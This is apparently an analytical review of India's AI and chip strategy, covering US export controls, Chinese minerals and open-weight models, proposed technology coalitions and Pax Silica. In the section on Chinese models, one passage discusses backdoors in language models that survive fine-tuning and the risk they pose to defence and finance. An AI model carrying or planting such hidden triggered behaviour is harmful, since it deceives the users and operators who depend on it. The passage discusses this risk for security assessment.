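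Kotasthane's main objection in 2025 was that the rule violated Tinbergen's Rule, the economic policy principle that each goal needs its own instrument. Washington was using export controls to stay ahead in AI, manage security risks, keep American firms selling abroad and pursue foreign policy aims. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives a similar list. These goals do conflict, since every chip sold abroad earns money for an American company and might end up in China. But the rule combined several instruments. BIS (2025), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, lists licence exceptions, a scheme for approved data centres and a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Kotasthane's criticism applies better to the tiers, a single ranking that had to serve security, trade and diplomacy at once.

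The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, Reddy, Panicker and colleagues (2025) thought it did so because the rule was too burdensome to enforce and was alienating friendly countries. They welcomed the repeal, although they believed India would have had enough chips even under the rule. They were more worried about investment, because multinationals run large technology offices in India, known as global capability centres, and a company that needed permission to install chips there might have moved its best work to a country in the rule's top tier. They suggested that the Indian government should reconsider its own purchases of GPUs now that the rule was gone.

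Three of the four authors, Prasad, Reddy and Panicker, also expected Washington to keep controlling AI in other ways, as they wrote in The Hindu in *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*. They were right, though the replacement took eighteen months. Until then, the Commerce Department had only said that it would not enforce the old rule. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres formally rescinded most of the old one, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

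The new rule has no tiers or national quotas. It requires licences for chips going to five countries, and India is not one of them. It also requires a licence for chips going to any country, including India, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. An Indian operator that takes on a large Chinese customer can therefore lose its easy access to chips.

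### Rivalry and rapprochement

*Heads you win, tails I lose*, an essay in the foreign affairs magazine *India's World*, argues that India loses whether the US and China fight or reconcile. When they fight, they restrict the flow of technology and materials, which hurts countries like India that the restrictions weren't aimed at. Washington needs China's neighbours less if the two reconcile, and that could slow "China+1", the trend of companies adding a second manufacturing country alongside China. The essay cites Trump's threat to impose tariffs on Apple for moving iPhone production to India. It sees full alignment with one bloc as the only way out, but rejects this as against India's long-term interests.

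The argument is inconsistent because India's gains from China+1 come largely from the rivalry, so the rivalry cannot be a pure loss. In *India's technology competition with China*, a Brookings podcast with Kotasthane, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council says that American pressure on chip companies to diversify has helped India, though she also worries that India would suffer if the competition escalated.

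US–China diplomacy on AI safety in autumn 2026 did not ease restrictions on the chip trade. After a summit in September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

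So far neither half of the argument has held up well. The new controls affected India's competitors in South-East Asia, and the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) suggested that they could help India become a data centre hub, since Reliance, Adani and Tata are working on large AI projects. Washington also remained interested in India after the thaw of late 2025, and brought it into Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain grouping, in February 2026. The essay's better point is that India cannot control whether US–China relations improve or worsen. It recommends open technologies, more foreign collaboration and spreading AI through the economy, which would be useful in either case.

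### Dependence on Chinese minerals

India's exposure to Chinese controls is mostly in minerals. Takshashila's estimate comes from *Assessing the Nature of India’s Critical Minerals Vulnerabilities vis-à-vis China* (Shetty, 2024), which starts with the 30 minerals the Indian government considers critical. For six of them, China supplied an average of more than 40 per cent of India's imports between 2019 and 2024: bismuth (85.6 per cent), lithium (82), silicon (76), titanium (50.6), tellurium (48.8) and graphite (42.4).

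Shetty then applies Kumar's six tests: whether the supplier is an adversary, whether India has alternatives, whether a cut-off would hurt the population, spread to other industries or threaten national security, and whether India would need a long time to build the missing capability. He classes silicon, lithium and titanium as critical vulnerabilities. He thinks India can deal with the other three in the medium term.

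The tests are rather easy to pass. Bismuth passes the population test although, according to Shetty's own table, the industries that use it do not directly affect a broad range of consumers. Titanium is in the most serious category even though Shetty thinks India's other suppliers could meet the country's needs without significant disruption.

A bigger problem is that the six don't include rare earths, which caused the most visible damage. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, in a dispute with Washington, one major Indian carmaker had to halve production, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #270*. Rare earths are probably missing because India buys many of them inside finished magnets and motors, which a study of mineral imports does not capture.

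IEEFA, an energy research institute, describes a "more mixed" picture than the lithium figure suggests. In its newer data, which run up to the financial year 2025, Ireland is India's largest supplier of lithium carbonate. But NCAER's *Critical minerals and dependence on China* finds that India's dependence has persisted for several minerals, and that its free trade agreements have not increased imports from partner countries.

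### India as a consumer-integrator

Kotasthane describes India's position in AI using Jensen Huang's "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. India is weak in energy. Its consumption per person is among the lowest of the major economies, and electricity regulation slows new supply. So India cannot run large numbers of inferior chips on plentiful power, as China does.

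India has skilled chip engineers, and nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips without making them have a design centre there, but foreigners own most of the intellectual property. Eight packaging and testing plants and one commercial chip factory are under construction. Indian engineers are also fluent in CUDA, which makes them employable worldwide but ties Indian software to Nvidia's chips. Kotasthane calls this supply access without capability ownership.

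India's data-centre capacity is also small, at about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of that in China or the United States, and the heat makes the centres harder to cool. India's prospects are better in models. In March 2026 the Indian company Sarvam AI released the weights of a 105-billion-parameter model, which it had trained from scratch on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. It does not match the frontier models, but Kotasthane thinks it shows that India can build its own models for particular uses.

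Applications are India's strongest layer, because its IT companies have spent three decades fitting other people's technology into businesses. Kotasthane therefore calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that consumes foreign chips and models and integrates them into services. Shah's account of the software industry supports this view, since India's software exports grew to $163 billion a year although Indians had a negligible role in developing the processors, operating systems and databases that the software runs on.

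That history is reassuring only if foreign suppliers keep selling. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Business Today in June 2026 that Washington was moving from controlling semiconductors to controlling software, and that India could not build its future on rented intellectual property alone. Bhandari (2026) goes further in *Build, Not Buy*, arguing that India should ask what the world needs instead of which applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. Kotasthane acknowledges the risk but considers full self-sufficiency neither achievable nor desirable. He would pay for it only in military AI, intelligence analysis and the protection of critical infrastructure.

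### The causal loop diagram

Kotasthane's brief includes a causal loop diagram with eight variables, starting with American chip exports to China. Arrows connect variables that affect one another. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions.

When American chip exports rise, Chinese firms build more of their AI on American chips and software. American chip companies spend the revenue on research, and their success leads to more exports. Kotasthane calls this loop the "ecosystem flywheel", and it is Huang's argument for selling chips to China.

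When exports fall, Chinese firms build less on American technology and work harder to replace it. They then produce more AI on Chinese hardware, which encourages them to replace still more. Kotasthane believes this substitution loop sustains itself once it has begun. It also damages the revenue loop, because American chip companies earn less as China produces more AI on its own hardware.

India's dependence on a single AI provider is a variable at the bottom of the diagram. Reliance on CUDA increases that dependence, and open-weight models reduce it. Kotasthane concludes that India gets such models either way, because Chinese labs can release them whether they train them on Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. But if Chinese substitution weakens the American chip industry, India's main supplier, he expects that industry to have less commercial reason to offer India reliable terms.

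He adds three things India could do. It could develop its own models, which would increase the number available. It could negotiate guaranteed access to computing power through Pax Silica, which would directly reduce its dependence. And it could fund open-source software that lets the same AI program run on any company's GPUs, which would reduce reliance on CUDA. Such software sits between the chip and the frameworks developers write in, such as PyTorch. Apache TVM, MLIR and ONNX Runtime already do parts of this job.

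The software would cost far less than a chip factory, and it would give Indian buyers more bargaining power with Nvidia. It would do much less to reduce India's exposure to US export controls. Kotasthane rules out Huawei's chips, and the other main alternatives to Nvidia's are also American and subject to the same rules. Even a powerful chip designed in India would probably be made in a foreign factory that uses American tools, which would bring it under the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

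The diagram also treats American exports in two incompatible ways. Kotasthane says that Washington sets them from outside the system, but in the revenue loop they rise with the industry's success. The loop makes sense only if chip companies can influence policy. They seemed to influence it in July 2025, when Washington allowed H20 sales again after Huang's lobbying, but not in November 2026.

The substitution loop has better support. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* (2026) reports a warning from the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant in chips. But if the loop sustains itself, selling chips to China again would not stop it, and Kotasthane's case for selling is weaker than it was in 2022.

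### Chinese models as inputs

Kotasthane writes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models "are not threats to India's AI ambitions; they are inputs." A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on hardware of its choice and adapt it to Indian needs, and neither Beijing nor Washington can take it away. He therefore wants India to stay out of any coalition that would restrict the release of open-weight models.

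American companies also find Chinese models useful. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using them, and that American firms were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs consider this a security risk. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

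Kotasthane agrees with part of this. He excludes Chinese models from defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure because nobody can audit what went into their training. He also cites research showing that a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) can survive later fine-tuning. He thinks fine-tuning deals with the main security concerns for ordinary business, since it can correct unwanted behaviour and undo censorship.

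His distinction is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but he does not say on which side banks, hospitals or telecoms companies fall. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning in a military system would also survive it in a bank's, though the damage it could do and the likelihood of anyone planting it would differ. If Congress adopted the House proposals, they could also affect Indian IT firms directly, since those working on American federal contracts would have to keep Chinese models out of that work.

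The supply of Chinese models is less certain than the diagram implies. The exemption in China's draft export controls covers models that labs have already released, and AsiaOne reported that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This suggests that Beijing wants these exports to continue, but even simplified licensing would let officials hold back a model that a lab has not yet released. India can keep the models it has downloaded, but they will quickly become outdated if better ones stop coming.

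The diagram also omits the possibility that Chinese labs lose access to American chips before they have enough of their own. The November rule has made that more likely. The labs might then release fewer or weaker models, or keep their best ones closed to earn more from them.

### Competition among India's suppliers

In the Brookings podcast, recorded before the brief, Kotasthane said India wanted the United States to win the technology competition, though he also favoured working with Chinese companies, even on some chips. By 2026 he was warning India not to endorse American technology denial. He reasoned that India benefits from several competing AI ecosystems, because a supplier without competitors has little incentive to offer reliable access on reasonable terms.

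His diagram, however, shows Chinese competition weakening American chip companies and making India's access less reliable. This is compatible with rival ecosystems being good for India only if the benefit comes from models and the harm from chips. India can use Chinese models, so competition between Chinese and American labs gives it a real choice. It will not use Huawei's AI chips, so competition in hardware gives it little to bargain with, and it is worse off if Nvidia suffers. India would then benefit most if China trained its models on American chips and published the weights, which is a much narrower claim than that rival ecosystems are good for India.

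The harm may also be smaller than he fears. A company that has lost its Chinese customers has more reason to look after its Indian ones, unless the loss is so great that it falls behind technically. Nvidia is unlikely to fall behind soon, because it still produces far more than Huawei. Indian buyers have more to fear from American policy, as the AI Diffusion rule showed. But the diagram has a variable for American chip exports to China and none for exports to India.

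## The case for India as a trusted partner in technology supply chains

India cannot make its own AI chips, and it has little influence over the governments that decide whether it may buy them. Since 2020 Takshashila's researchers have proposed that India respond by pooling its strengths with a few countries it trusts. Their view of which countries to include has changed, most of all on the United States.

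### Bubbles of trust and the Quad

In the Takshashila Institution's November 2020 column *India should create bubbles of trust with its geopolitical allies*, Nitin Pai argued that India should build "bubbles of trust" with one partner at a time and then see whether they could merge. He had in mind the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. He took the idea from the "air bubbles" that governments set up during the pandemic so that people could fly between their countries.

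Pai made a fuller version of the case in 2021, in *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*. He argued that countries were retreating from globalisation because Chinese firms could sell almost anywhere while China kept foreign technology companies out. He didn't want a return to free trade on those terms, but he thought technological sovereignty would also fail, because no country can match the combined inventiveness of the rest. His middle path was for the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) to form a bubble by integrating their information industries, from semiconductors to online platforms. Unlike a trading bloc, the bubble would take new members that shared its values and had something to add.

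Pai thought replacing China was neither practical nor desirable. Each Quad country imported more from China than from the other three combined, which he saw as both the reason for the plan and a limit on it. Much of what he asked governments to do would be slow, such as raising confidence in one another's courts, and he gave little detail on how to do it.

In April 2021, Kotasthane set out a plan for chips in *Siliconpolitik*, beginning with the reasons self-sufficiency fails. Chip factories quickly become outdated. TSMC's planned $12 billion plant in Arizona would start making 5-nanometre chips in 2024, by which time those chips would no longer be the most advanced, and catching up would take another huge investment. Factories are also only one part of the industry. Even Intel, which made most of the chips it designed, relied on 16,000 suppliers.

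He therefore proposed more modest goals for governments. Together, they should have enough spare capacity to prevent an adversary from dominating the supply chain, and enough expertise in every part of it to stay ahead of that adversary or even constrain it. He thought the Quad could do this because its members had different strengths.

| Country | Main strengths | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software and manufacturing equipment | High costs of making and packaging chips |
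| Japan | Materials, including nearly 70 per cent of the world's etching gas and 57 per cent of its silicon wafers | Little chip design |
| Australia | Minerals such as lithium, silica and gallium | No large chip companies and little risk capital |
| India | Design engineers | Little intellectual property and no large commercial chip factory |

Kotasthane wanted the four Quad countries to pool money for factories, including ones for older chips of 28 nanometres and above, which electric cars and 5G radios would still need. These factories could give priority to chip designers from Quad countries. He also proposed a joint fund to cut the cost of design software, since high licence fees were one reason Indian firms kept selling design services instead of their own products. Other proposals included faster visas for engineers, more compatible export controls, and joint work on RISC-V, a free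 standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out.

The Quad's obvious gap was leading-edge manufacturing. Kotasthane wanted to bring in Taiwan and South Korea later, because he expected countries outside the Quad to hedge if asked to join at the start. He also warned that the members might compete instead of cooperating, and that the United States would be the most tempted to do so, since it already dominated design and equipment.

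That warning held up better than the plan. Five years later, Kotasthane observed that the United States, Japan and the European Union were each trying to build chip capacity on their own terms. American reshoring, or bringing factories home, leaves less room for partners like India if Washington subsidizes the same kinds of plants. Kotasthane argues that these subsidies are unsustainable because factories in expensive places will need them indefinitely. He may be right about the economics, but governments can support uneconomic factories for a long time when they consider them a matter of security.

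### Coalitions without the United States

In January 2026, Pai and four colleagues kept the phrase "bubble of trust" but excluded the United States from it. *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion* (Sharma, Kadiyala et al., 2026) describes the United States as volatile and transactional and China as structurally adversarial. It recommends twelve "sectoral plurilateral blocs", small coalitions that each cover one field and exclude both powers while they are forming. The paper rules out the Quad as such a bloc because Washington dominates its agenda. It credits the Quad with work on vaccines, critical minerals and maritime surveillance, but mentions no shared chip factories.

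The brief's model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, whose six members handed control of production quotas and prices to common institutions. The members came to depend on one another, so each would be worse off leaving than staying. The brief recommends that India start with three pilots, in space, digital public infrastructure and AI, and add the other blocs only after those have worked.

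The AI bloc would combine French open-weight models, money from the United Arab Emirates, Japanese chipmaking and Indian engineers. Its first project would be a multilingual language model, trained on a cloud shared by the four countries and offered in African and Asian markets. The members could also develop open alternatives to CUDA and American chip-design software. A later bloc with Vietnam, Japan and Indonesia would make electric-vehicle batteries and could hold a joint stockpile of rare earths.

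The battery plan is the more convincing of the two. Indonesia has about a third of the world's nickel reserves, Japan has the battery technology, and no American monopoly could block it. The AI bloc would have trouble with hardware because Japanese factories use American tools, so US law could still control advanced chips made there. Japan and the Emirates also attended the first summit of Pax Silica, a US-led technology grouping, so they have reason to be careful about building a rival to American technology.

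The brief recommends that India continue its "westward tilt" to get capital, markets and technology, while dealing with China for infrastructure investment and market access. The blocs are meant to protect India if either the US or China uses India's dependence against it.

### What India can offer

All these plans assume that other countries need India, and the best evidence that they do is in chip design. Kotasthane estimates that India has about 20 per cent of the world's chip designers, and he counts 30,000 engineers who design nearly 3,000 chips a year. In the Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026), an interview he gave to the US Embassy's magazine, he calls talent India's quickest route to strategic leverage. He points out that the United States faces a shortfall of 300,000 engineers and 90,000 technicians by 2030.

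India would find this leverage hard to use, though. Many of these engineers work for American companies, which own the designs. Nvidia or Qualcomm could not easily replace its Indian staff, but the Indian government could not withhold their labour without putting its own citizens out of work. Kotasthane warns that the countries where the intellectual property is registered could restrict Indian firms in a crisis, and he wants more Indian companies that own their designs.

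India has much less to offer in manufacturing so far. Besides the eight assembly and test plants and the factory for ordinary silicon chips, *Siliconpolitik v2025* (Kotasthane, 2025) lists a plant for compound semiconductors, which use materials such as gallium nitride and are important for military radar. All of these projects were approved and under construction in September 2025, and Kotasthane described them as under construction in April 2026, so the list does not show what India can supply now.

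The silicon factory, at Dholera in Gujarat, would meet less than 10 per cent of India's demand. In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, Kotasthane (2026) expected it to open in late 2028 and to need another year or two to improve its yield, the share of chips that work. In December 2025 he had written that India would be an operational part of the chip manufacturing chain by the time Pax Silica's policies turned into action. Given the expected opening date, that would hold for silicon chips only if the policies took about three years to turn into action.

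Indian factories will also face a difficult market when they open. In his slides, Kotasthane counts 107 new chip factories due worldwide by 2030 and predicts a glut of older chips, with a "China Shock" of cheap exports. He concludes that such factories need guaranteed customers, and that accreditation as a "trusted foundry" would help win them. That status would give buyers a reason to pay an Indian chipmaker more than the Chinese price. Kotasthane told the embassy's magazine that the cheapest chip used to win, but that under Pax Silica "the trusted technology wins". Defence ministries may well pay extra for trusted chips, but carmakers and appliance makers have less reason to unless governments require it.

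India also offers strength in applications and a large market. Kotasthane thinks no strategy against China can succeed if it ignores either.

Other countries' trust in India is a separate matter from its capabilities. When the AI Diffusion rule put India in its middle tier in January 2025, Kotasthane suggested that chip leakages to Russia were the probable reason the US had left it out of the top tier. To fix that, India would have to police its re-exports to American satisfaction, not just add engineers and factories, and its relationship with Moscow makes such policing politically harder. Takshashila's proposals give far more attention to India's capabilities than to this problem.

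### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. The name refers to silicon, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that its declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once. The list for the first summit included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the Emirates and Australia, but not India.

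Indian commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub* warned that such groups protect their members first in a crisis and write rules that outsiders must follow. Kotasthane was less worried in the Takshashila Institution's *Pax Silica Minus India*, speculating that India had probably declined to join until Washington dealt with its tariffs on Indian goods. He noted that India had joined the Mineral Security Partnership, an earlier US-led group, a year after its launch, and he expected the same to happen with Pax Silica. He wrote that Pax Silica could turn out to be a paper tiger without India, Taiwan, France or Germany.

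India joined even sooner than that precedent suggested. *Inside the Tent*, published by India's World, reports that the American envoy, Sergio Gor, invited it in January, and *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart* (Singal, 2026) reports that it joined on 20 February. Kotasthane later recalled predicting that India would join once it had signed a trade deal with the United States. His December post had only speculated that the trade dispute explained India's absence, but he was right that the absence was temporary.

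In the Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica*, he said membership gave India a seat where the rules were being written, but said only that it "could" help Indian firms get preferential access to computing power, models and markets. He also found that the official fact sheet contained many announcements but little policy. In the April interview, he said people should judge the initiative by what it delivers.

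The first serious test came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens, according to ThePrint's *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026). The Wire reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality in time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

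India had been a member of Pax Silica for four months, and earlier in June it had reportedly joined a select group of countries with access to a preview of Mythos, but it received no exemption from the order. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the meantime, New Delhi said that Washington had pledged to keep AI available to India (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). The pledge has some value because it suggests that India could raise the matter at a high level, but a licence exemption written into American rules would be much harder to withdraw suddenly.

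The second Pax Silica summit met in Washington that same month. webindia123's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* (2026) reports that more than 30 governments and economies attended. The US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, announced PaxPass, a $50 million scheme to speed up trusted cargo through Panama, and Foundry School, an advanced manufacturing training programme run with Stanford University. India Gazette's *Excited to partner India* reports talks between Helberg and S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, on chipmaking, AI adoption and critical minerals. None of this gives India preferential access to chips or models. A faster route through Panama is also of limited use to India, because its trade with Europe, the Gulf and East Asia does not go that way.

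Membership of Pax Silica may give India a hearing in Washington, but it has not protected other participants from American controls. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, Washington began to require export licences for five places, including Singapore, which had been on the list for the first Pax Silica summit. The Netherlands had been on that list too, and members of Congress are trying to restrict ASML's sales through the MATCH Act. India was not among the five places, but neither were many countries outside Pax Silica, so its membership probably does not explain why. NDTV's argument that insiders come first in a crisis therefore looks weak so far.

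### Alignment and its costs

Some Indian critics think the country gave up too much to join the coalition. An editorial in the Deccan Herald warned that the terms of membership could limit India's dealings with outsiders and require it to align its AI rules with the group's. It noted that the European Union, Canada and Taiwan had kept more freedom by taking part without signing. A column in The Asian Age argued that the coalition's rules would now limit India's strategic autonomy, its long-standing policy of avoiding commitments that restrict its choices.

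Desai (2026), in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, takes a middle position. She calls India's entry "selective technological alignment" and thinks a country with India's capabilities can negotiate fair terms. Her case is stronger because Pax Silica has so far required little of its members, so India cannot have given up much by joining. It would give up more if the group later adopted binding rules.

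Takshashila's researchers don't agree on how closely India should work with Washington. Sharma and Prasad argue in their India's World article, *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, that the United States cannot be India's sole reliable technology partner. They want India to collaborate widely and build basic strengths while it still can. The magazine's essay on great-power rivalry rejects full alignment with either side and makes a similar case from history. India's nuclear and space programmes survived later embargoes partly because Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and France had helped them early on.

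That history is a good argument for joining even an unreliable coalition, because India would keep the skills after losing access. It also makes the "westward tilt" compatible with refusing full alignment. India can accept what the United States offers, as long as it does not promise to shun other countries.

Such a promise is most likely to become an issue over AI models. In July 2026 Kotasthane placed India "clearly on the Western side" in semiconductors and critical minerals, but argued it should work with all sides on AI models. He had already advised India to refuse to join any coalition that would restrict the release of open-weight models.

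This is hard to reconcile with Kotasthane's account of Pax Silica. In the April interview he explained that the group counts technology as trusted if its provenance, "from raw mineral to deployed AI system", runs through aligned countries. An Indian software firm that builds a bank's customer service on Alibaba's Qwen would fail that test, although he thinks such firms are among the main assets India brings to the group. The Carnegie Endowment also sees Pax Silica as an attempt to spread American technology and contain Chinese technology. If members turned Kotasthane's definition into a rule, India would have to give up either cheap Chinese models or its standing as a trusted supplier. The obvious compromise would be to apply the test to chips, minerals and sensitive systems and exempt ordinary business software. India is better placed to argue for that as a signatory than from outside.

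The problem could shrink if Beijing stops the flow of models first. Kotasthane predicted in July that China would put export controls on its most advanced open-weight models before 2028. Two weeks later, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) wrote in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that gradual restrictions would most likely begin in late 2028. They reason that Beijing will wait until a few large companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign developers depend on Chinese cloud services, and further free releases do little more damage to American labs. The dates conflict, but on either forecast India can rely on free Chinese models for only a few years.

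The three authors advise India to avoid depending on any single source, "Chinese or American", and to build its own strength in a few areas such as applications, data and fine-tuning. They expect labs elsewhere to fill the gap if China closes its models. This gives the proposed AI bloc with France, Japan and the Emirates a clearer purpose than it had in January. India would still depend on American chips, but an open model trained by the four countries would keep working if Washington cut off access, as it did in June, or if Beijing stopped releasing new models. The four would have to keep paying for new versions, however, or Indian companies would soon go back to whichever American or Chinese model was better. ThePrint's article also cites the June cut-off in arguing that India should help lead a coalition.
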